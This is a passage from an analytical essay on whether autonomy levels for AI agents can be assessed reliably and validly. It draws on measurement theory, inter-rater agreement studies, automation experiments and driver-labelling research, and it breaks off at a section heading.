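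He also held that the consequences of using a score are evidence about its validity, but he separated two kinds of harm. If a hospital rejects an agent because a badly worded form gave it the wrong level, the form is at fault. If the level is accurate and the hospital still loses a useful agent, the dispute is about the hospital's policy, and a better form will not settle it.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computing. It lists seven kinds of evidence, from whether the results look plausible to what happens when people use them. One of its cases closely resembles the use of autonomy as a stand-in for danger. American health systems used models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Many of the models used the cost of a patient's care, which was easy to count, to represent the patient's need for care,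 which was hard to measure. Black patients had often had less access to care, so they had lower costs than white patients with similar needs. Cost therefore understated their need, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between two measures proves little if nobody has validated either of them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) illustrates this with an invented test, "IntelliBench", said to measure general intelligence because models that do well on older tests also do well on it. If the older tests never measured intelligence, the match is evidence against IntelliBench. All of the tests might instead be tracking the size of the model and the amount of its training data. Several agent schemes derive from the driving levels, so an agent may get similar levels on two of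 them only because the schemes share that origin.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate the stages at which a measurement can go wrong. People narrow a broad idea, such as autonomy, to an explicit definition, then build an instrument, such as a questionnaire for reviewers, and use it to produce results. If one reviewer puts Codex at Level 2 and another at Level 4, they may be using the same definition but reading the questionnaire differently, in which case clearer instructions would help. Or they may disagree about what autonomy is, in which case clearer instructions would only hide the disagreement, because whoever wrote them would have settled it without saying so. Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and affected groups to take part in arguments about definitions, which is hard when the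 definition is implicit in a scoring rule.

AI developers have done little of this work so far. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. More than half gave no definition of what they were testing or used a contested one, and slightly under half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation, and cites research showing that tests of agents do not support the productivity claims based on them. These findings are about tests rather than level schemes, but a capability level based on benchmark scores has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks.

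Theorists also disagree about what validity requires. Freiesleben contrasts Cronbach and Meehl's network, and Messick's focus on interpretation and use, with the stricter view of the psychologist Denny Borsboom. For Borsboom, an attribute must exist and must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for attributes like a language model's "reasoning", and prefers the network. Borsboom's standard is easier to meet for permissions, because an approval setting exists and makes the agent stop and ask. A scale that records only who must approve what therefore needs little theory behind it. It needs more when people also treat it as a measure of general independence or of danger.

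### How names and targets change behaviour

Naming a category encourages reification, which means treating the category as a real thing. The military roadmaps that the Defense Science Board criticised did this by treating levels as official milestones. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, has made a similar complaint about the DSM's diagnoses. Jacobs and Wallach describe how people come to treat a measurement as the thing it measures and stop noticing the assumptions behind it.

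They find a similar view in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's book on classification, and illustrate it with a website that refuses to create an account until the user picks "Male" or "Female". The website's records will then show everyone as one or the other. A purchasing form with one box for an agent's level would have the same effect. Someone would enter "3" for an agent that works at Level 2 on some tasks and Level 4 on others, and the company's records would later appear to show that every agent has a single level.

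Categories can also change what they classify, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a *looping effect*. People who learn how doctors or officials have classified them may change their behavior, and the experts may then have to revise the category. Hacking was writing about human beings, who can know and care about their labels. Something similar can happen with an agent even if it doesn't know its level, because the people who build and sell it do and can redesign it in response.

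Those people may have a reason to aim for a particular level. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it to control people. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores and used the ratings in employment decisions. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. The ratings were also unstable. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

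A less scrupulous company that wanted a low level for its agent could submit the parts separately if the whole system would rate higher, as with ExxonMobil's drilling-data agent. A developer could also have an agent assessed in a cautious default mode that most users will turn off. Carmakers already use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which Porter and colleagues attribute to regulatory uncertainty about where Level 3 begins.

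Goodhart's law is weaker when a target closely matches its purpose. If a level requires an off switch that works within a second, and inspectors test the switch, a developer can meet the target only by building what the inspectors want. Developers also have little reason to manipulate a level that appears only in a glossary. The risk of manipulation is greatest when a level affects a company's costs and an assessor must assign it from the company's own description.

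### The case for a rough number

Supporters of coarse categories can reply that people do not need to agree on precise definitions to work together. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer made this point in 1989 with a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Professional biologists there depended on amateur collectors and trappers, who took part for quite different reasons. The groups cooperated through shared things such as specimens, maps and standard forms for field notes. Star and Griesemer called these *boundary objects*, meaning things that are loose enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all to recognise.

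People in different jobs at a company could use "Level 3" for different purposes. An engineer might connect it to a list of permissions, a lawyer to a contract clause and a risk officer to a schedule of reviews. They could usefully discuss "the Level 3 agents" without settling what autonomy is, and a precise definition that suited the engineer might be useless to the lawyer. Bowker and Star show how one set of categories, such as the International Classification of Diseases, can serve doctors, statisticians and insurers. They also stress that any classification makes some things easy to see and others hard.

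The idea of boundary objects is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban levels until they are precise. But in the museum, the specimens and field notes travelled with the labels. When a company tells a customer only that its agent is "Level 3", the customer gets the loose shared meaning without the engineer's list of permissions. The idea therefore supports using levels in conversation more than using a bare number in a contract.

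A second reply is that a measure can be useful before anyone has shown it is valid, and that people often find out what they are measuring by using it. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as an example. People began with the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. They found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in line with that feeling, that different observers agreed on the reading, and that it gave more regular results than touch did, such as nearly constant melting points. By the time physicists explained why, people already trusted the thermometer over touch, even though its agreement with touch had been their first reason to believe it.

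Intelligence tests have a similar history. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions, and would have dropped it if they hadn't. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for what was distorting the teachers' judgement. Autonomy levels could also start from experienced reviewers' impressions and improve as people compared them with records of interventions and errors. Messick (1990) says in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it, so people don't have to settle a scheme's validity before using it.

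The thermometer improved because people could compare it with things that didn't depend on it, such as melting points. A level scheme has no such check if the company using it keeps no record of how its agents behave, or if the only evidence about a Level 4 agent is that a reviewer called it Level 4. Cronbach and Meehl's story also leaves out what happens to people who act on early readings that turn out to be wrong.

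The third reply is that the alternatives to a single number are worse in practice. Porter and colleagues instead rate a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including how far people have spelled out its task in advance and how quickly its environment changes. That allows nearly 1.7 million different profiles. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the method in two rounds, each applying it to an AI system. In the first round, 57% said the process was easy or took no more than some effort. After Porter and colleagues clarified the descriptions and added examples, everyone in the second round said so.

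Several people still found it hard to choose between Levels 2 and 3 on some dimensions. Another person asked whether the doctor using a decision-support tool counts as part of the system. One suggested that a team from several disciplines should do the rating, which many companies would find expensive if they had forty agents to rate. The evaluators liked the resulting charts, but the study tested whether the method was usable and useful, and people can find a method easy to use while applying it differently from one another.

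Eight dimensions are even harder to turn into rules than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four. The Defense Science Board's alternative is harder still to put on a form, since it consists of questions for designers and has no categories. But a rule can use one or two properties instead of a whole profile or a combined level. The company with agents X and Y could require a second approver for any single payment above $100. That rule would apply to Y's large payments and would not affect X, and nobody would need to give either agent a level.

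## Whether assessors give the same agent the same level

In a simple test of a level scheme's reliability, two people rate the same agents separately and count how often they agree. That count overstates reliability, because they would agree some of the time even if both were guessing.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 agents. Each puts 80 at Level 3 and 20 at Level 4, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned those ratings at random, both would have chosen Level 3 for 64% of the agents (0.8 × 0.8) and Level 4 for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), on average. They would therefore have agreed on 68% by chance.

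Kappa measures how much the assessors agreed beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gives the formula as (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

The low figure reflects a real problem. The assessors agree on 70 Level 3 agents but only 10 Level 4 agents, and half of the agents that one assessor puts at Level 4 get Level 3 from the other. If Level 4 triggers a safety test, whether an agent has to take the test depends heavily on which assessor rates it.

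Kappa also depends on how many agents fall at each level. If each assessor had put 50 agents at each level and they had still agreed on 80, expected agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.6. The raters in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gave all 11 benchmarks the same score on one dimension. They agreed completely, but kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Readers therefore also need the raw agreement and the spread of ratings.

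Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, whether the assessors are one level apart or four. Quadratic weighting, a common alternative, weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels, so Level 1 against Level 5 counts 16 times as much as Level 3 against Level 4. This makes sense if one-level disagreements do little harm, but some matter a great deal. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives Levels 3 and 4 the same effect on an agent's risk tier but puts any Level 5 agent in the highest tier, whatever its other scores. Two assessors who often disagreed between Levels 4 and 5 could have a high weighted kappa and still disagree about which agents need the strictest controls.

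### Rating what developers say they want

Some of the highest recent agreement figures come from *You Shall Not Pass!* by Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026). They asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they wanted AI to help with their work and what they did not want it to handle. They divided the answers into 1,535 responses, each about one task, and coded each response for the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept. They used the scale adapted from Endsley and Kiris, in which the AI has no role at L1, only makes suggestions at L2, acts with human consent at L3, acts unless a human vetoes it at L4, and acts with minimal human involvement at L5.

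Three language models from different companies separately coded each response using explicit rules, and the majority label was used. Each model checked for signs of refusal, suggestion, approval, veto and so on, starting with the lowest autonomy level and stopping at the first match. If a developer wanted AI to write tests but insisted on approving them, the response got L3. About 8% of responses fell between two levels and got a label such as "L2–L3".

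Two researchers then recoded 67 participants' answers. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.94 with each other, and 0.95 and 0.92 with the models. People and models can evidently apply a five-level scale consistently when the rules are explicit and they all read the same short text.

Rating an agent is harder than coding developers' answers. A developer who writes that AI may draft something "but I sign off" has almost stated the level, whereas someone assessing an agent has to work out from its settings, documents and behaviour whether anyone signs off. Choudhuri and colleagues also excluded 412 people whose answers had too little content to code, but a reviewer cannot exclude an agent because its vendor's documentation is too thin.

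The answers also give reason to doubt that a tool should have one level for all its uses. The median developer accepted L3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, but only L2 for design and planning and for work such as mentoring and communication. A coding assistant approved at L3 for everything would have more freedom in design work than most of these developers wanted. Setting a level for each task, as Liu and Liu propose for clinical software, would fit their preferences better.

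However, who is using the tool may matter even more. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they gave them in 11 activities, on a five-point scale. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Developers were least likely to give agents high autonomy in planning, but even there 13% let the agent work independently. An assessor who wanted to rate Claude Code as people use it would have to specify which users the rating covers.

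Part of the gap between developers may come from the scale itself, since two people could give the same agent different levels. Wu and colleagues first planned to use the five user roles of Feng and colleagues as the answer options in their questionnaire. People who tried it out found those options difficult and slow to interpret, so the final version used a simpler scale from close supervision to independent work. This was only a pilot, but the participants were developers, and companies are supposed to apply Feng's scale to their own agents.

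### Reading the code

An assessor can avoid some of these differences between users by rating the software as its developer built it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this by reading agents' code without running it. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and rated each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether it consults a human, and how easily people can observe it.

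Much of the evidence comes from settings in the code. In AutoGen, for example, one setting controls when the agent asks for human input. "Always" means after every step, which counts as lower autonomy, and "never" counts as higher. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container that keeps it from altering the host machine.

Three researchers scored ten applications and then reached a consensus. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 across all the attributes. It was 0.67 for how agents interact, 0.65 for human input, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

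The mix of applications may explain much of the low score for actions. The consensus put eight applications at the higher level and two in the middle, the same 80–20 split as in the example above. If the individual ratings had a similar spread, a kappa of 0.30 means that any two researchers agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 80% for how agents interact, where kappa was more than twice as high. The researchers therefore probably agreed about equally often on both attributes but had trouble identifying the few exceptions on actions. Cihon and colleagues point out that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, so the AutoGen settings do not show everything an application can do.

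Code inspection also misses behavior that depends on use, such as how an agent adjusts to its user's replies, what it does in an unfamiliar situation or how its actions change its surroundings over time. Even the setting for human input can mislead, because an agent that consults the user may direct several others that never do. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

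They kept the five scores separate, so their kappa doesn't show whether the researchers would have agreed on one overall level.

### The missing test of a published scale

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had independent assessors rate the same real agents on an already published scale, such as Feng's, and reported how often they agreed. Cihon and colleagues come closest, but their researchers used a scale introduced in the same paper. Liu and Liu called for such a test of their clinical levels only in late November 2026. The AI Agent Index did report 37 discrepancies in 1,350 fields, but those fields cover facts of all kinds. Psychiatrists, by comparison, have run field trials that measured agreement on individual DSM diagnoses using kappa.

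Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rated systems that automate scientific research on a scale from L0 to L5. A second coder rated ten of the systems again without knowing the first ratings. The two coders agreed on 90% of the ratings for what each system's developers had released, such as code and prompts, but on only 50% of the autonomy levels. The first coder had read the full papers and the second only the abstracts, so some of the disagreement must come from the second coder having less evidence. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the levels as coarse labels. A company buying an agent may likewise have little more than the vendor's summary to go on.

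Agreement was higher in *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and handle software vulnerabilities. Its two raters gave the same autonomy level to 88% of the steps they both rated, with a kappa of 0.83. But when they scored the 16 most recent entries in the review's grid themselves, they matched an automated pipeline's level on only 10. Together with the results from Microsoft, this suggests that people apply a scale fairly consistently once they have the same evidence, and that much of the disagreement arises in gathering it.

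Real agents have also been scored by one person working alone. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) rated six systems, including Claude Code and ChatGPT, from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. Airi, a companion system that Presgraves had built, got by far the highest average. Presgraves discloses the conflict of interest, but without a second rater nobody can tell how much it affected the result.

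The largest test is older and covers AI systems in general. In *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), 361 people recruited online made 1,831 classifications from short descriptions, using four frameworks. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. Under the best of three simple frameworks, people rated impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for only two. That framework called its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception". People did better with those names than with "high", "medium" and "low", and they also did better when given a table summarising the levels.

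One of Aiken's systems predicted interactions between drugs. Under the fourth framework, 76% of participants gave it medium autonomy, while the experts had rated it low. Measuring only how often participants agreed with one another would not have revealed this difference. The experts also sometimes disagreed among themselves. The participants were members of the public with very little information, so trained reviewers might do much better. Still, anyone publishing a scale can easily provide descriptive names and a summary table.

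### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues would rely less on an assessor's impression and more on a test. They consider code inspection a useful first check but object that it misses how the agent and user interact. In their proposed *assisted evaluation*, an assessor chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, then has the agent attempt the tasks without help. An agent that reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks is at Level 5.

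If the agent fails, it tries again with a standby user, either a person or another AI agent. At first this user only approves or rejects what the agent proposes, as a Level 4 user would. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice, as at Level 3, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The user keeps a record throughout, and the assessor compares it with the description of each level. To save money, the assessor can start at the level they expect and then try more or less help.

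This procedure seems to measure capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% when a user approves its steps. The agent gets Level 4, but it would get Level 5 if the pass mark were 65%. It would also get Level 5 with the 80% pass mark if its developer installed a model that completed 82% of the tasks alone, even with the same permissions.

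The test works worst for an incompetent agent that never asks for help. Such an agent's design puts it at Level 5, since its user can only watch it or switch it off. But if it completes only 30% of the tasks alone, it fails the first round, and it can't accept help in the later ones. The assessor would have to leave it without a level, or modify it to take advice and then give it a low one. A reviewer who treated low levels as safe could then pay the least attention to an agent that makes many mistakes with nobody checking them.

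The test does detect some design choices. A capable agent that must wait for approval will get stuck when no user is there, so it will correctly miss Level 5. But some agents ask and then carry on if nobody answers, which AutoGen allows. Such an agent could pass the first round and get Level 5, even if its user normally answers every question.

The difficulty comes from combining two quantities. Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure how much human involvement an agent requests, but their procedure finds the least involvement it needs to pass. These amounts differ when an agent is cautious and requests more than it needs, or is overconfident and requests less. An overseer would especially want to know about overconfidence, so assessors should report both quantities instead of combining them into one level.

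The test is easier to interpret when it compares versions of one agent. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a supply-chain system with five versions of its instructions, based on Feng's levels. At L1 the system must get approval before carrying out its suggestions, and at L5 it must work around any obstacle without involving the user. If the model and tools stay the same, a change in the measured level should come mainly from the instructions.

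Other researchers deliberately include success in their definition of autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level by the most complex task it can complete reliably without help. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an agent also needs to finish its work to get a high autonomy score. These measures help a manager decide which jobs an agent could do alone, but they don't show whether anyone has allowed it to.

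*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a measure that depends less on success. It divides the number of points where a human must step in by the number of consequential decisions. If an agent makes 20 such decisions in a task and must stop for a human at five of them, the rate is 0.25, however well it does the job. A separate figure records how often it succeeds. Assessors would still have to agree on which decisions are consequential. If one assessor counted only ten, with the same five stops, the rate would double to 0.5. But the assessors could compare their lists and find the decisions they disagreed about, which is much harder when one has written only "Level 3" and the other "Level 4".

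## Experiments on automation levels and on the labels users see

Even if every reviewer rated an agent Level 4, an overseer would still need to know what to expect from a Level 4 agent. A level would be most useful if it predicted whether overseers will notice when the system goes wrong and be able to correct it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s with navigation aids, simulated power plants and cars, and a few researchers have begun to test it with AI agents.

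### Losing track of an automated task

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and a program that recommended decisions (an expert system). They varied how much people decided for themselves, from everything to nothing, using the five-level scale that Choudhuri and colleagues later adapted for developers. Then the program failed, and people had to decide without it.

People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. How well people followed what was happening depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working through the decisions to watching the program make them.

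Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested a finer scale of ten automation levels on 30 university students. The students had to eliminate boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, earning points for each one they eliminated and losing points for each one that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In some rounds the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and the students had to carry on by hand.

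The level number was a poor guide to how well the students did. They dealt with the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer at Levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where they shared the planning with the computer. Kaber and Endsley suspected that sharing the planning overloaded them. But the most boxes got through at Level 1, which had no automation, and fewer got through as the level rose. A designer's choice of level would therefore depend on which result mattered more.

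Part of the problem is how the levels are defined, because moving up a level can give the human one task back while taking another away. At Level 7 the computer draws up the options and the human picks one. At Level 8 the computer picks, but the human again helps draw up the options. In this experiment, the results depended a good deal on whether the computer helped make the plan or carry it out, and hardly at all on who picked the option.

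*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation of a weapons task with partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation.

### What 18 experiments show together

Single experiments like these are small and disagree with one another. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA), meaning how much of the work the machine does. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for a trade-off in which more automation helps while the machine works but hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder.

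The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which scored an experiment +1 if people did better at every step up in automation, −1 if they did worse at every step, and 0 if the degree of automation made no difference. The average score for routine performance was +0.51 over 16 experiments. It was −0.34 over nine experiments for performance after the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 over 11 for people's awareness of the situation. People felt they were working slightly less hard as automation increased, but this result varied widely between experiments.

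These figures give the direction of an effect but not its size. The meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a delay of two seconds and a delay of two minutes could count the same. An insurer could not use −0.34 to work out how many more accidents to expect at Level 4 than at Level 3.

The loss was steepest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In a hospital, that is the difference between software that suggests a diagnosis and software that recommends a treatment. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, that figure comes from only two studies, both by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. One of the studies, *Human Performance Consequences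 of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three automated aids. People could plausibly lose track of the situation when automation starts helping them choose, but other researchers need to test this.

If the boundary is real, many agent schemes put the most emphasis on the wrong step. On Liu and Liu's clinical scale, the boundary falls between A0, which provides information, and A1, which gives advice. Reviewers are more likely to worry about the step from A2 to A3, where the software starts acting without a doctor's authorisation for each case. That step still matters because it removes a check on the software, but a doctor who has only been approving recommendations may already be worse at working without them.

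The meta-analysis also included no experiments that compared a machine that did more of the analysis with one that took more of the actions, because nobody could say which was more automated. Such comparisons cause the most trouble when overseeing agents, for example when an overseer compares a research agent with a payments agent.

### Trained crews in a simulated nuclear plant

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures, and the experiment compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and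 Skraaning also didn't find the expected changes in workload or in performance when something failed.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the computer system kept working. Automation that helps a crew deal with faults could easily be an advantage in that situation. In the same way, a coding agent might help engineers fix a crashed server, but they would learn nothing from that about how they would cope if the agent itself had deleted the server's files.

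They also object to how the study measured awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to show a difference in performance. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they were followed the predicted trend, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

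The two sides seem to have had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier preview, apparently of the same experiment, listed its task performance result under routine work. According to Wickens and colleagues, the final paper treated the stuck valve as the failure and stated that the study had no measure of routine performance.

Given the objection about the valve, the experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But there is also very little evidence that the effect holds for professionals. Of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that didn't use students, only one measured how people coped after the automation broke down. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference to how well they coped.

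### Do levels help designers?

David Kaber, one of the researchers behind the ten-level scale, opened a debate on automation levels in a 2018 journal issue and wanted the levels to be more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explains that each level should describe how people are likely to perform, how hard they will have to work and how well they will follow events, in both normal and abnormal conditions. His example was SAE's scale for cars. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he wanted drivers at Level 3, where the car does the driving under some conditions, to be more involved in navigating and monitoring the road and the system.

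A table like Kaber's would be very useful to overseers, who could look up a level to see how closely to monitor the people supervising the machine. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could fill in such a table. Researchers had wanted large amounts of data on human performance since the 1950s and still did not have it, and complex systems behave in ways that no table of separate tasks predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept of levels was the problem, and that adding detail would therefore not help.

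They give two examples of people who tried levels at work and found them unhelpful. Several airlines first defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the resulting combinations can't be ranked in a single order. After some experience, the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker who had reviewed two of the best-known scales asked whether anyone in the room found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

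Those reports from practice have no comparison group, and a show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence. The airlines' experience is more persuasive because they had a reason to keep a simple policy if it worked. Their problem also closely resembles the one with Codex, whose users set its sandbox and approval policy separately.

Other contributors took positions in between. Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the original ten levels, thought that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective" and expected design to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error. Endsley kept levels but made them one variable in a broader model that also covers the machine's interface. According to Kaber's summary, Missy Cummings, who studies how people work with automated vehicles, found that levels help designers only to classify a system.

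Even if an overseer just wants to classify agents, sorting them by level saves time only if agents at different levels need different treatment. On the evidence so far, a higher level is some reason to expect trouble when the system fails, at least among people with little training. But an overseer can't tell from the level how much trouble to expect, or which of two quite different systems will cause more.

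### What drivers infer from a name

Users usually see a brand name rather than a level. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, tested what drivers infer from such names. He surveyed 2,005 drivers about five driving systems, giving them the names but not the makers or any description. All five systems were Level 2, so the driver had to keep watching the road.

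Among drivers surveyed, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four systems, which included Cadillac's "Super Cruise" and Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". All five had the same SAE level, so the difference came from the names and whatever people had already heard about the systems. Many drivers also misunderstood the systems with less misleading names.

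A survey measures first impressions, but owners later learn more about their cars. In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by an American motoring organisation, published an experiment in which 90 people received a short training session about a driving system. One group's training called the system "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do, while the other's called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's duties. Both groups received accurate technical details. Across three driving situations, an average of 42% of the AutonoDrive group wrongly expected the system to act to avoid a crash, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Because the name and the emphasis of the training changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name alone contributed.

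Once people have used a system for a while, its name may affect their expectations less than what it lets them do. In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems and asked whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Among Super Cruise users 53% were, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise's name was less misleading than Autopilot's in Teoh's survey, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. Drivers who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to buy a Cadillac or a Tesla, which would explain some of the difference.

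Drivers don't seem to think in SAE's levels even after trying two of them. For *Levels of What?* (2021), Fjollë Novakazi and colleagues had 20 people ride in a car that imitated two levels of automation on real roads, then interviewed them. The participants talked about traffic and road types, what the car could handle, and how much attention they had to pay. Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that labels should cover these topics, with wording such as "Watch the road at all times" instead of "Level 2".

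A coding agent's label could likewise read "This agent can delete files in this folder without asking you". But if the agent works well for a month, the user may stop worrying despite the label, as many Super Cruise drivers seem to have done.

### From operators and drivers to people supervising agents

The delays Endsley and Kiris measured should be less dangerous when someone is reviewing an agent's code, because the reviewer can often stop the agent and take an hour to think, whereas a driver or a plant operator may have seconds to take over. But the meta-analysis covered complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves, and agents often fail without stopping. An agent might delete the wrong records, report that it has finished and start on its next task. Its supervisor has to notice the mistake before skill at manual work can help, and most of the older experiments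 on takeover didn't test whether people notice.

Experiments on driving are more relevant to how people divide their attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers using automation had worse awareness than manual drivers when they did something else at the same time. It noted that drivers of highly automated cars have far more opportunity to do so than drivers using cruise control, who still have to watch the road. Findings on today's partly automated cars are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often, while others did not.

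People often use an agent so that they can do something else. A developer who starts Claude Code and then answers email is much like a driver using a phone, except that nobody expects the developer to keep watching. An autonomy level describes how much attention the agent needs, but two users of the same Level 4 agent may give it very different amounts.

Improving the agent could make this worse. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware people are and the less able they are to take over. *Human control of AI systems* argues that the out-of-the-loop problem is more urgent with AI because it can take on such complex tasks. It cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of a flight from Rio to Paris, where operators could neither work out what had failed nor fix it. Both accidents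 are serious warnings, but neither involved an AI agent. A supervisor who can restore yesterday's files can also undo some of an agent's mistakes, and the pilots had no comparable way to recover.

Direct experiments with agents are still rare. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. They varied whether people took part in planning the task, in carrying it out, in both or in neither. The agent could work well when it had a good plan and people helped carry it out. But people too easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible. Showing users the agent's plan, as Feng's Level 4 agent does, may therefore not be enough for them to catch a bad one.

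Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands suggests the same thing, but it did not compare user roles, so it can't show whether people would have caught more of the commands at a lower level of autonomy.

There appears to be no published experiment testing whether people catch more of an agent's errors when they are shown its autonomy level. A company could run one cheaply by planting ten mistakes in an agent's work and giving the work to three groups of reviewers. One group would see only "Level 4", another would see a sentence listing what the agent can do without asking, and the third would see neither. If the first group found no more mistakes than the third, the company would have little reason to put the level on the screen.

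## What deployed agents show about assigned levels

A company running that experiment would first have to decide which level to show on the screen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigned levels to 30 products and gave most of them a range of levels.

### Thirty products on Feng's scale

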